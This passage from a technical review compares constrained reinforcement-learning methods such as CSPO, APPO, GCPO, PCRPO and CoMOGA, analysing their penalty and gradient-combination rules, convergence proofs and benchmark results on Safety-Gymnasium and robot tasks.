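CSPO's problem has the same KKT points as the problem without its penalty. Every KKT point meets all the cost limits, and the penalty is zero wherever the limits are met. Because the penalty is squared, its gradient is also zero there, even when a cost is exactly at its limit. The penalty therefore drops out of the KKT conditions and leaves the multiplier unchanged.

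The proof holds for any finite weight $\omega$, so it gives no reason to prefer weights based on steepness.

Belouadah and colleagues also bound the time CSPO needs to get close to a KKT point. The bound is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error, so halving the error could take 64 times as many updates. They take the bound from an existing theorem about a single, fixed objective, but the program changes the objective every round by recomputing $\omega$, and the proof doesn't account for that.

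A further result concerns individual updates. If the reward gradient is no longer than $G_r$ and the cost gradient no longer than $G_c$, a small enough step is certain to reduce any violation above roughly

$$\frac{G_r\, G_c}{\alpha}.$$

Below that threshold, the reward can still push the cost up until the multiplier grows. The threshold is almost three times as high at $\alpha = 0.3$ as at $\alpha = 0.85$. Multiplying all rewards by ten also raises it tenfold, so CSPO depends on the scale of the reward even though its correction doesn't depend on the units of the cost.

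### The same kind of penalty without steepness

*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2023) had already combined multipliers with quadratic penalties in a method called APPO. Its effective coefficient on constraint $i$ is $\max(0, \lambda_i + \rho\Delta_i)$, the same form as in the multiplier network from the section on oscillation. All constraints share one penalty factor $\rho$, which is also the dual step size. Near the solution, the penalty makes up for a multiplier that is still too small. If the multiplier is 0.5 short of its final value and $\rho$ is 0.2, the cost is about 2.5 above its limit, and a larger $\rho$ would reduce this excess. Dai and colleagues prove that a finite $\rho$ is enough for the penalised problem to have the same solutions as the original.

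APPO's penalty term also acts below the limit. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the coefficient is 1 at the limit and falls to zero once the cost is 5 units under it. Dai and colleagues say this lets the penalty warm up before a violation. It also relaxes the penalty sooner when there is slack than the ordinary Lagrangian method, which would keep the coefficient at 1 until the multiplier changed. CSPO applies the whole multiplier below the limit and adds its correction only above it. A correction that waits for a violation can come too late if the cost estimates are delayed. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to multipliers with plain quadratic regularisation.

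APPO also treats constraints uniformly when it updates the penalty factor $\rho$. It multiplies $\rho$ by a constant greater than 1 whenever a combined measure of all the violations exceeds $1/\rho$, and it never lowers $\rho$. Repeated collisions would therefore also increase the penalty factor for lane departures. In Dai and colleagues' tests, APPO had the best or joint-best return within the limit on seven of eight tasks, but each task had only one limit, so they didn't test the shared factor on several constraints. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, also combine PPO with exact quadratic penalties. They used their method on a real gear-assembly robot after training only in simulation, and report more successful assemblies and lower peak contact forces.

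The two penalties damp oscillations differently. CSPO's correction is a proportional control term with a gain of $\alpha/\lVert g \rVert^2$ that switches off below the limit. Suppose the cost is a straight line, the reward pushes it over the limit, and the policy's learning rate is 1. In continuous time, the cost then settles without dipping below its limit if

$$\alpha \ge 2\,\lVert g \rVert \sqrt{\eta_\lambda} \;\text{ for CSPO}, \qquad \rho \ge \frac{2\sqrt{\eta_\lambda}}{\lVert g \rVert} \;\text{ for an unscaled penalty.}$$

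(The second condition assumes a separate dual step size.) For the one-parameter car from the section on oscillation, both thresholds are 0.4. If the cost were four times as steep, CSPO would need $\alpha = 1.6$, which is above its maximum of 1, while the unscaled penalty would need only $\rho = 0.1$. So CSPO damps the slow swings caused by the multiplier less well on steep costs, but it is better at avoiding overshoot in a single step. An unscaled penalty overshoots the limit in one step if $\eta\rho\lVert g \rVert^2$ is greater than 1, which happens with the steeper cost even at $\rho = 0.1$. CSPO's correction can't overshoot the limit on a straight-line cost if $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are at most 1.

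### Results on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues trained agents on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with one cost and a limit of 25. Four are navigation tasks, where a point robot or car must reach goals or press buttons, and five are locomotion tasks with a speed limit. The table gives return and then cost, each averaged over the middle half of the results from five seeds and the last 100 of 500 rounds.

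| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.79 / 23.7 | 21.78 / 22.0 | 6.36 / 25.1 |
| PointButton | 10.15 / 24.4 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 1.39 / 24.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.11 / 24.0 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 6.23 / 24.6 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 |
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 |
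| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 91 / 4.8 | 64 / 30.5 | 67 / 24.7 |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, compared with five for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO also had the higher return on every task except CarGoal, where PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit. Many of the differences are small, and on PointGoal and Ant, for example, the 95% confidence intervals for the returns overlap. The clearest improvement is on Hopper.

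HalfCheetah is the clearest exception to the paper's statement that CSPO consistently achieves the best returns on the locomotion tasks. CSPO's return was 2,008 at a cost of 15.5. PID-Lagrangian reached 2,798, and FOCOPS, which first solves for the best action probabilities and then fits a network to them, reached 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. Caution alone doesn't explain CSPO's lower return, because C-TRPO, which builds the limit into the restriction on each policy update, reached 2,749 at a cost of 15.3.

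The conference poster by Belouadah and colleagues lists six of the nine tasks, but not HalfCheetah. In their abstract on the conference website, they claim an average improvement of 15.6% in return under the constraints, but don't specify which tasks and competing methods went into the average.

The comparison with PID control is also less informative than it looks, because the controller's gains probably didn't suit the navigation tasks. A well-tuned PID controller can nearly reproduce the ordinary multiplier update, so it shouldn't do much worse than PPO-Lagrangian. But the PID controller tested scored 6.36 on PointGoal, where PPO-Lagrangian scored 21.78.

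### Whether steepness explains the faster recovery

The researchers also measured how CSPO recovers from violations. *Time to safety* is the number of rounds from the start of a violation until the cost is back within its limit. The table below averages the paper's individual results over the nine tasks. The last column uses the paper's "number of violations", which must count single rounds over the limit, since separate violations of the reported lengths wouldn't fit into 500 rounds.

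| Method | Rounds to recover | Rounds over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 4.5 | 78 |
| APPO | 4.3 | 117 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 8.5 | 126 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.3 | 115 |

CSPO and APPO both recovered almost three times as fast as PPO-Lagrangian, although APPO does not use steepness. CSPO was faster than APPO on six tasks and slower on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Most of the faster recovery therefore seems to come from adding an immediate penalty, whether or not it depends on steepness.

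CSPO spent fewer rounds over the limit than APPO on every task, partly because its costs often ended up further below the limit. The gap is largest on Hopper, where CSPO spent 13 rounds over the limit and ended training with an average cost of 7.1, while APPO spent 129 rounds over and ended at 23.6. An agent that stays close to its limit will cross it more often by chance, but it will usually recover quickly because those crossings are small. This could also make APPO's recovery times look better than they should.

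CSPO differs from APPO in more than measuring steepness. APPO's penalty also acts below the limit, and its penalty factor started at 0.2 on all nine tasks, while CSPO used one value of $\alpha$ for navigation and another for locomotion. These differences weaken Belouadah and colleagues' argument that CSPO's gains over APPO and PPO-Lagrangian isolate the benefit of measuring steepness. A cleaner test would run CSPO with $\omega$ fixed at a well-chosen constant, but the paper doesn't include one.

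A more direct test ranks the violations on three tasks by the length of the cost gradient and takes the flattest 30% and the steepest 30%. *Reward preservation* is the return after recovery divided by the return before recovery.

| Task | Flat: rounds to recover, reward preservation | Steep: rounds to recover, reward preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63, 1.02 | 5.25, 0.99 |
| Humanoid | 2.33, 1.00 | 6.17, 0.99 |
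| HalfCheetah | 4.19, 1.04 | 7.45, 1.00 |

According to the paper, CSPO moves more cautiously in steep regions, giving up speed to preserve reward. It did take longer to recover there, but it also preserved slightly less reward than in other regions, so the figures show no benefit from the caution.

The formulas suggest a simpler explanation for the delay. If reward and cost increase in the same direction, the reward term raises the cost by $\eta\lVert\nabla_\theta J_r\rVert\lVert g \rVert$ per update, which grows with steepness, while the correction lowers it by $\eta\alpha\Delta$ regardless of steepness. So the steeper the cost, the more of the recovery has to wait for the multiplier. The multiplier lowers steep costs faster, though, which partly offsets this. Violations in steep regions may also have been larger from the start. Without the same breakdown for PPO-Lagrangian or APPO, we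 can't tell whether CSPO handles steepness better than they do.

### Choosing α and the multiplier settings

The researchers used $\alpha = 0.3$ for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. They recommend a large value where violations tend to be sudden and large, and a small one where violations build up gradually. When they varied $\alpha$ on PointGoal, larger values brought the cost down faster but temporarily reduced the return. They also varied the cost limit there and report that training remained stable.

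For designers who don't know what violations to expect, the paper proposes an adaptive version,

$$\alpha = \min\Big(1,\; \frac{[\Delta]_+}{d + \varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is again a small constant. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives $\alpha = 0.2$, and any cost of 50 or more gives 1. The correction then grows with the square of the violation, so it is very weak near the limit. On four navigation and four locomotion tasks, this version kept costs under control about as well as the fixed values but didn't consistently improve the return. With a limit of zero, even a tiny violation would set $\alpha$ to almost 1, so the rule would no longer distinguish small violations from large ones.

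CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's settings. Changing the dual step size mostly affected early training, and starting values between 0.001 and 0.05 led to similar results. A starting value of 0.1 lowered returns and kept the cost below its limit throughout training. This is surprising because, with the printed update rule and the dual step size of 0.035 used in the main experiments, a cost 3 units under its limit would reduce a multiplier of 0.1 to zero in one round. An overly cautious start may have led the policy into a poor local optimum, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

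### Noisy and nearly flat gradients

The strength of the correction to the parameters is $\alpha\Delta/\lVert g \rVert$, which grows without bound as the gradient approaches zero. If the violation $\Delta$ is 5 and the gradient's length $\lVert g \rVert$ is 0.01, the estimated distance to the limit is 500, and the straight-line approximation is unlikely to hold that far from the current policy. A nearly flat cost may only mean that no small change to the policy helps.

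To limit the problem, CSPO adds $\epsilon$ to the squared length, keeps the resulting weight between a lower and an upper bound, and takes a moving average of the weight over successive rounds. The paper's list of training settings doesn't include the values of $\epsilon$, the bounds or the averaging coefficient.

The upper bound prevents extreme corrections, but it also removes the adjustment for steepness where the cost is flattest. Once $\omega$ reaches its maximum, the correction is an ordinary quadratic penalty with a fixed factor. Fixed bounds also make the method depend on the units of the cost again, because changing the units can move the weight outside the bounds.

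The moving average can prolong an error. Suppose the weight is normally 1, its upper bound is 100, and each new value counts for 10% of the average. If one batch contains almost no collisions, its gradient may be close to zero and its weight 100. The correction is probably switched off in that round, because the measured cost is below the limit. But the average jumps to 10.9 and takes another 22 rounds to fall below 2, so the next real violation could receive a correction several times too strong. Averaging the squared gradient length before inverting it would be safer, because the weight in this example would rise only to about 1.1.

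Noise more often has the opposite effect in a network with thousands of parameters. Random errors in the gradient estimate for each parameter add to the gradient's squared length. If the true squared length is 1 and the errors contribute 9, the measured value is about 10 and the weight is a tenth of what it should be. The bias is worst for flat costs, which CSPO is supposed to weight more heavily.

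Noise in the cost estimate, by contrast, makes CSPO more cautious. Suppose the true cost is exactly at its limit and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. About half of the estimates will be above the limit, and the average of $[\Delta]_+$ will be about 2 instead of zero. So when CSPO uses estimates, the correction doesn't vanish at the KKT point. The multiplier can compensate by settling at a lower value, but it can't go below zero. If its optimal value is small, the policy may end up with a cost below the limit.

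### Two broken limits at once

For several constraints, CSPO gives each one its own $\alpha_i$ and weight $\omega_i = 1/\lVert g_i \rVert^2$ and adds up the corrections. According to the paper, this corrects each constraint independently, based on its sensitivity. But no experiment in the paper or its appendices sets more than one limit, and the conclusion leaves multiple constraints to future work.

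The corrections are independent only if the gradients are perpendicular. Suppose the policy is breaking limits $i$ and $j$, and leave out the reward and the multipliers. The two corrections move the parameters by

$$-\eta\left(\alpha_i\frac{\Delta_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\,g_i + \alpha_j\frac{\Delta_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j\right).$$

Taking the dot product with $g_i$ gives the first-order change in cost $i$:

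$$-\eta\left[\alpha_i\Delta_i + \alpha_j\Delta_j\,\text{sim}(i,j)\,\frac{\lVert g_i\rVert}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\right].$$

The first term is the intended reduction in cost $i$. The second is a side effect of correcting constraint $j$, and the ratio of the gradient lengths makes it large when cost $i$ is steep and cost $j$ is flat. If the gradients conflict, this side effect raises cost $i$.

Suppose a car is 2 units over its collision limit, with a gradient of length 10, and 3 units over its limit on slow driving, with a gradient of length 0.5. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is −0.6, and both values of $\alpha$ are 0.3. The slow-driving cost falls by $0.88\eta$. The collision correction alone would lower the collision cost by $0.6\eta$, but the slow-driving correction raises it by $10.8\eta$, so the car ends up further over its collision limit.

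Distances make the condition simpler. Let $D_i = \Delta_i/\lVert g_i \rVert$ be the distance to limit $i$. With equal values of $\alpha$ and a cosine similarity of $-c$, cost $i$ rises whenever

$$D_i < c\,D_j.$$

The constraint closer to its limit loses out. In this example, the distances are 0.2 for collisions and 6 for slow driving.

The multipliers can stop this increase quickly, because each multiplier's effect on its own cost grows with the square of the length of that cost's gradient. A collision multiplier of just over 0.1 would cancel the increase if the other multiplier were zero. With a dual step size of 0.035 and a violation of 2, it would reach that value in two rounds. The risk is therefore greatest early in training, or after a long period of slack has reduced the multiplier to zero. The increase lasts longer if the program caps the multipliers or updates them slowly.

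Redundant constraints have the opposite problem. With a cosine similarity of 0.9 instead of −0.6, the correction for slow driving would lower the collision cost by $16.2\eta$, 27 times as much as the collision correction itself. The collision cost could end up far below its limit, and the car would lose reward unnecessarily.

CSPO in effect finds the shortest step back to each limit separately and adds the results. The shortest step that reaches both limits also depends on the angle between the gradients, so finding it requires solving for both constraints together.

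### Steepness is not importance

The length of a cost's gradient doesn't measure how bad that cost is. In the example, CSPO pushes 30 times as hard against slow driving as against collisions because the slow-driving cost is flat.

The gradient's length also depends on how the network represents the policy. Suppose a programmer stores one parameter at a tenth of its value and has the network multiply it by 10 before using it. The car drives the same, but the gradient with respect to that parameter is now ten times as large. If that parameter dominates the gradient, $\omega$ falls to about a hundredth of its previous value. Belouadah and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary length with one based on the Fisher matrix, which measures how much a step changes the policy's action probabilities. That would largely remove this dependence, but it still wouldn't rank collisions above slow driving.

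If the car can meet every limit, the designer doesn't strictly need to rank them, because the final policy must satisfy them all. But some limits may stay broken for a long time during training, and it matters which ones. The designer could give collisions a larger $\alpha_i$ than slow driving. In the example, the collision cost would stop rising only if its $\alpha_i$ were more than 18 times slow driving's, say 0.95 and 0.05. That ratio depends on the current distances and the angle between the gradients, so a fixed pair of values wouldn't protect the collision limit throughout training.

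## Choosing a joint direction: gradient projection and CoMOGA

CSPO corrects each violated constraint separately, so its corrections can conflict. An alternative is to choose a single update direction that takes all the gradients into account. Researchers first used this idea to balance reward against a single cost, and CoMOGA later extended it to several rewards and constraints.

### The minimum-norm direction and GCPO

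Write $h$ for the reward gradient $\nabla_\theta J_r$ and $g$ for the gradient of a single cost, so that $-g$ is the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a standard method for problems with several objectives, mixes the two directions and picks the shortest mixture:

$$\min_{\beta_r,\, \beta_c \ge 0} \; \lVert \beta_r h - \beta_c g \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta_r + \beta_c = 1.$$

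If both weights are positive, the shortest mixture has the same dot product with $h$ as with $-g$. A small step along it therefore raises the reward and lowers the cost by equal amounts. If the shortest mixture is zero, then to first order no small step can improve one without harming the other, and MGDA stops.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues object in *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (AAAI 2023) that this update points closer to the shorter gradient. Suppose $h$ has length 1, $-g$ has length 4, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. The weights are 0.86 on reward and 0.14 on cost, and the update lies 41 degrees from $h$ but 79 degrees from $-g$. A step of length 1 lowers the cost by 0.76, while the same step straight along $-g$ would lower it by 4, so an agent far over its limit would recover slowly. If the cost had the shorter gradient, the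 agent might become too cautious to explore.

MGDA also doesn't use the cost limit in its calculation, so it can stop at a policy that breaks the limit, or at one that keeps a car perfectly safe by never moving it.

GCPO, by Zhou and colleagues, makes two changes. The first, *gradient rebalancing*, divides each gradient by its squared length before finding the shortest mixture. The longer gradient becomes the shorter one, and the improvements become proportional to the squared lengths of the original gradients, or 1 to 16 in the example. Zhou and colleagues reason that a long gradient belongs to an objective that is still far from its optimum. CSPO does the opposite and pushes less hard on a steep cost. Neither interpretation of gradient length is reliable in general, because the length also depends on the units of the cost.

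The second change, *gradient perturbation*, caps the reward's weight $\beta_r$ at a threshold so that the agent can give up reward to get back within its cost limit. The algorithm lowers the threshold by a fixed amount if the cost hasn't improved enough in the last iteration, and raises it by the same amount if the reward hasn't improved for some time. Because the threshold is stored and adjusted according to recent results, it works partly like a multiplier.

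On six Safety Gym tasks with one cost and a limit of 25, GCPO's average cost was within the limit on all six. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on four tasks and MGDA on two. A TRPO version of the Lagrangian method also met it on only two, but exceeded it by less than 1.5 on three of the other four. Without rebalancing, GCPO met the limit on three tasks and earned less reward than the full method on all six. Without the cap on the reward's weight, it met the limit on none.

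### Projecting only when the gradients conflict

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose a formula according to the angle between $h$ and $-g$. If it is 90 degrees or less, their method, PCRPO, averages the two. If it is larger, PCRPO removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, and averages what is left:

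$$v = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Big(h - \frac{h \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\Big) - \Big(g - \frac{h \cdot g}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, h\Big)\right].$$

To first order, a step along $v$ neither lowers the reward nor raises the cost. The plain average can do either.

Projection does not always produce a longer vector than plain averaging when the gradients conflict, although the paper gives this as its argument for projection. For gradients of lengths 2 and 1 that point in almost opposite directions, the projected average is close to zero, while the plain average has a length of about a half. Even a longer vector would be little reason to prefer projection, since a higher learning rate has the same effect.

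When the gradients conflict, PCRPO's direction is identical to GCPO's rebalanced direction before the cap, as multiplying out the formulas shows. The two methods differ mainly in how they use the limit. PCRPO uses the joint direction only when the cost is within a band around the limit. It follows only the cost gradient when the cost is above the band, and only the reward gradient when the cost is below it. With a limit of 25 and a band of 20 on either side, PCRPO would combine the gradients at costs between 5 and 45. Without the band, it would switch abruptly between the two gradients, as CRPO does. The researchers introduced the band to reduce the resulting oscillation.

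Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO achieved higher reward and better safety than CRPO on two tasks from their own Safety-MuJoCo benchmark. On simulated Hopper and Ant robots, PCRPO stayed safe where PPO-Lagrangian did not, and its reward was higher on Hopper and comparable on Ant. They present these results as learning curves. When several costs exceed their limits, PCRPO picks one at a time, so it doesn't resolve conflicts between costs.

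*Safe and Balanced* (Gu et al., 2025) later extended the idea to constrained problems with several objectives and introduced a benchmark for them. *KFCPO* (Lim and Yoo, 2025) developed it by combining a "margin-aware" adjustment of the reward and cost gradients with an approximation of the Fisher matrix that takes less computation.

### CoMOGA turns objectives into requirements

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Constrained Multi-Objective Gradient Aggregator (CoMOGA). It trains agents that have several objectives and several limits, such as a walking robot that should follow a speed command and save energy without losing its balance. The user gives each objective $j$ a preference $\omega_j \ge 0$, and the preferences add up to 1.

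Take one objective with gradient $h$. The best step of length $\delta$ points along $h$ and raises the objective by about $\delta \lVert h \rVert$. That step is also the shortest one that raises the objective by at least $\delta \lVert h \rVert$. So "raise the objective as much as possible" can become "raise it by at least this much", which has the same form as a safety limit. With several objectives, CoMOGA requires a share $\omega_j$ of the full improvement from each:

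$$\min_s \; \lVert s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_j \cdot s \ge \omega_j\, \delta\, \lVert h_j \rVert \;\text{ for all } j, \qquad J_{c_i} + g_i \cdot s \le d_i \;\text{ for all } i.$$

The first set of conditions stops any objective from falling, to first order, and the second keeps every predicted cost within its limit. If the answer is longer than $\delta$, the program shortens it to $\delta$. (In the experiments with safety limits, Kim and colleagues measured the length of a step with the Fisher matrix. The examples here use ordinary length.)

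Suppose an agent has one objective with gradient $(1, 1)$ and two costs with gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$, as used earlier. The steep cost is at its limit, the flat cost is 0.1 below its limit, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The shortest allowed step is $(0, 0.14)$, which the program shortens to $(0, 0.1)$. The reward rises by 0.1, the steep cost stays the same, and the flat cost rises by half its slack. The flat cost doesn't affect the direction because the step keeps it below its limit. GradS, by contrast, might drop the steep cost's penalty because the two cost gradients conflict.

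The scale of the objectives doesn't matter. Dividing the first condition by $\lVert h_j \rVert$ leaves only the direction of $h_j$, so multiplying a reward by 10 changes nothing. The second condition is also unaffected by scale, because changing the units of a cost multiplies its gradient and its slack by the same factor. By contrast, in the Lagrangian method with uniform weights, the early build-up of the penalty scales with the square of that factor.

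*Scale-Invariant Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on an earlier version of CoMOGA, tested this on a four-legged robot by multiplying its energy-efficiency reward by 10 and by 0.1. CoMOGA found much the same range of policies each time. A variant that added up the objectives produced policies clustered at one end of the range.

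### Multipliers without a memory

The solution of the small problem has the form

$$s^\star = \sum_j \nu_j h_j - \sum_i \lambda_i g_i,$$

where the $\nu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ are non-negative. These numbers are the problem's own Lagrange multipliers. CoMOGA is free of multipliers only in the sense that it doesn't store any. The program calculates them from the current gradients and costs, uses them for one step and then discards them. There is no running sum to lag behind the cost, which is what makes ordinary multipliers oscillate.

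Constrained Policy Optimization also recalculates its penalty coefficient at every update, yet in Zhou and colleagues' tests it exceeded the cost limit of 25 on all six tasks. So dropping the running sum isn't enough, and a method also needs accurate linear predictions of cost and a reliable way to recover from a violation.

If no step satisfies all the conditions, CoMOGA leaves the policy unchanged, which is correct at a KKT point. In the example, if the flat cost were also at its limit, the reward gradient would equal 0.5 times the steep gradient plus 2 times the flat one, and no allowed step would raise the reward.

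But the program can also stop too early. Suppose the reward gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the steep cost is 0.2 below its limit. The required improvement needs a step of 0.1 in the first parameter, which would raise the steep cost by 0.4. The program then has no solution, so the policy does not change, although half the step would be safe and would still raise the reward. The convergence proof avoids this problem by shrinking $\delta$ over time, but the listed setting for the tasks with limits is a single value of 0.05. Noise in the next batch might also cause the policy to start changing again.

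### When a limit is already broken

If any cost is over its limit, CoMOGA ignores the objectives and solves

$$\min_s \; \lVert s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i} + g_i \cdot s \le d_i \;\text{ for all } i.$$

This is the joint version of the calculation that CSPO performs for each limit separately. The car in the earlier example was 2 units over its collision limit and 3 units over its slow-driving limit, with gradients of lengths 10 and 0.5 and a cosine similarity of −0.6. CSPO's two corrections together raised the collision cost. The shortest joint step has length 7.65 and would bring both costs back to their limits if the straight-line predictions hold that far. When the program shortens this step, both violations shrink by the same fraction.

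CoMOGA's optimization problem also includes the limits that the agent already meets. Suppose the steep cost, with gradient $(4, 0)$, is 1 unit over its limit, and the flat cost, with gradient $(-0.5, 0.5)$, is 0.05 under its limit. The shortest correction for the steep cost alone is $(-0.25, 0)$, which would raise the flat cost by 0.125 and break its limit. CoMOGA's correction is $(-0.25, -0.15)$, which leaves both costs exactly at their limits.

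The same example exposes a gap in the convergence proof. Kim and colleagues prove that, for policies stored as tables, a slightly modified CoMOGA converges to a policy that meets all the limits and that no other policy meeting them beats on every objective. Their proof uses a general theorem that allows almost any bounded weights, so it doesn't show that CoMOGA's weights are better than others. One condition of the theorem is that a recovery step puts no weight on a limit the agent is meeting. They claim that CoMOGA satisfies it, but in the example the flat cost gets a coefficient of 0.3 while it is under its limit. The proof therefore doesn't cover conflicts between a broken limit and one that the agent has nearly reached.

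With the settings that Kim and colleagues list, the modified version also rescales every nonzero step to length $\delta$, regardless of the size of the violation. A long correction for a tiny violation could push a cost well below its limit and reduce reward unnecessarily.

### Results against Lagrangian baselines

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on six tasks with safety limits. In two of the tasks, one with a four-legged robot and one with a two-legged robot, the robot had to follow speed commands and save energy under three limits on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. In the other four, from Safety Gymnasium, one or two robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with one limit per robot.

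The baselines used Lagrange multipliers or something close to them. LP3, introduced in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022), treats constraints as extra objectives and adjusts the preference given to each during training. Other baselines added multipliers to CAPQL and PD-MORL, which maximise a weighted sum of objectives, and to CAGrad, which avoids gradient conflicts.

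Each algorithm produces a range of policies for different preferences. The main score, *hypervolume*, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes those policies match or beat, counting only policies that meet the limits. Averaged over five seeds, CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on all six tasks and met every limit. The final paper plots these results as curves, but the preprint gives numbers for an earlier version of CoMOGA, which used a different recovery step and kept a small margin below each limit. The table shows hypervolume and the number of limits met on the tasks with more than one limit. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

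| Task | CoMOGA | LP3 | CAPQL | PD-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 4.94, 3 of 3 | 4.64, 3 of 3 | 0, 2 of 3 | 0, 0 of 3 |
| Two-legged robot | 7.07, 3 of 3 | 0.11, 3 of 3 | 0, 3 of 3 | 0, 2 of 3 |
| Two point robots | 38.6, 2 of 2 | 31.9, 0 of 2 | 17.1, 2 of 2 | 0, 2 of 2 |
| Two cars | 65.9, 2 of 2 | 9.6, 0 of 2 | 51.4, 2 of 2 | 0, 0 of 2 |

The algorithms differ in much besides their use of multipliers, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of replacing multipliers. In the final paper's settings, CAPQL and PD-MORL learned from batches of 256 samples with a multiplier learning rate of 0.00001. CoMOGA and LP3 used batches of 10,000, and LP3's multiplier learning rate was 30 times higher. A baseline with a hypervolume of zero may also still have learned something. The final paper measures hypervolume from a reference point based on the best policies of all the algorithms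 combined. If the preprint did the same, a baseline would score zero whenever none of its policies both met the limits and reached that point.

Two ablations on the walking robots are more informative. In one, Kim and colleagues kept CoMOGA's treatment of the objectives but enforced the limits with Lagrange multipliers, and the costs became unstable. In the other, they kept the small optimisation problem for the limits but summed the objectives, and the costs remained stable while the hypervolume fell. So solving for the limits directly seems to stabilise costs, at least compared with ordinary multipliers. The ablations didn't include a multiplier damped by PID control or a quadratic penalty.

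Neither ablation isolates the effect of conflict between costs, because the drop in hypervolume came from conflicts between objectives. An informative test would compare CoMOGA with a Lagrangian method under the same limits and vary how strongly the cost gradients oppose each other.

Costs can fluctuate under CoMOGA too. When the researchers varied $\delta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 on the four-legged robot, larger steps sped up learning but made the costs less steady, though the costs stayed within their limits. The researchers also note that the trained policies may cover only a narrow range of trade-offs, because no update is allowed to lower any objective.

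### FPMCO projects policies instead of gradients

According to OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, PCPO first updates the policy to improve the reward, then projects it back onto the set of policies that meet the constraint.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply projection to several limits in *Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments*, a letter in Frontiers of Computer Science that cites PCPO. They call their method First-Order Projection-based Multi-Constraint Optimization (FPMCO). According to the publisher's announcement of the same title (Frontiers Journals, 2026), FPMCO splits the problem into smaller ones and projects onto the set of allowed policies for each constraint. It measures the distance between policies by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares their action probabilities. It uses only first derivatives, so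 it needs less computation than methods that also use curvature.

According to the announcement, FPMCO earned higher rewards than other algorithms while respecting several limits. The tests used a new benchmark, Safe Constrained Isaac Gym. The announcement doesn't name the other algorithms or give the size of the improvement, so it is weak evidence about how FPMCO compares with multipliers or CoMOGA.

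A known difficulty with projecting onto one constraint at a time is that meeting one limit can break another. In the earlier example, the steep cost was 1 over its limit and the flat cost was 0.05 under. Projecting onto the steep limit gives the step $(-0.25, 0)$ and puts the flat cost 0.075 over. Projecting from there onto the flat limit puts the steep cost back over its limit, by 0.3. If the constraint sets are convex and overlap, repeating the projections converges to a point that meets both limits, but a single pass may not reach one.

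### A joint direction is still a weighted sum

All of the gradient methods in this section end up with a positive multiple of $h$ minus a non-negative multiple of each $g_i$. With one reward, dividing by the reward's coefficient gives the general update from the first section, with particular effective coefficients on the costs. For conflicting gradients, write $A = \lVert h \rVert$, $B = \lVert g \rVert$ and $-c$ for the cosine between $h$ and $-g$. PCRPO's effective coefficient on the cost is then

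$$\frac{A\,(B + cA)}{B\,(A + cB)}.$$

The next table compares the rules on the two gradients from the start of the section, which have lengths 1 and 4 and an angle of 120 degrees between them. Every step has length 1.

| Rule | Effective coefficient on cost | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | −0.28 | −3.88 |
| Minimum norm (MGDA) | 0.17 | +0.76 | −0.76 |
| Projection (PCRPO, or GCPO without its cap) | 0.375 | +0.19 | −3.02 |
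| Sum of unit-length gradients | 0.25 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| CoMOGA with the cost at its limit | 0.125 | +0.87 | 0 |

A Lagrangian method with a multiplier of 0.375 would take the same direction as PCRPO. The joint methods differ from weighting in how they find the coefficients. An ordinary multiplier depends on the history of violations and does not depend on the angles between gradients. The joint methods calculate coefficients from the current gradients, and CoMOGA also uses the current slack.

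Because CoMOGA keeps no history of past violations, it avoids one source of delay but loses a way to correct persistent errors. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier keeps rising as long as the recorded costs exceed the limit, even if the cost gradient is inaccurate. CoMOGA estimates both costs and gradients from neural networks that predict future cost. If those networks underestimate a cost by 2 units, CoMOGA can keep the true cost 2 units above its limit indefinitely. Kim and colleagues found that standard prediction networks were often too biased for the limits to be met reliably, so for the tasks with limits they used networks that predict 25 quantiles of the future cost instead of a single value.

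### What a joint direction needs

Computing a joint direction requires a separate gradient for each cost, as the GradS filter does, but also a gradient for each objective and the dot product of every pair of gradients. For CoMOGA, this work grows with the square of the number of gradients.

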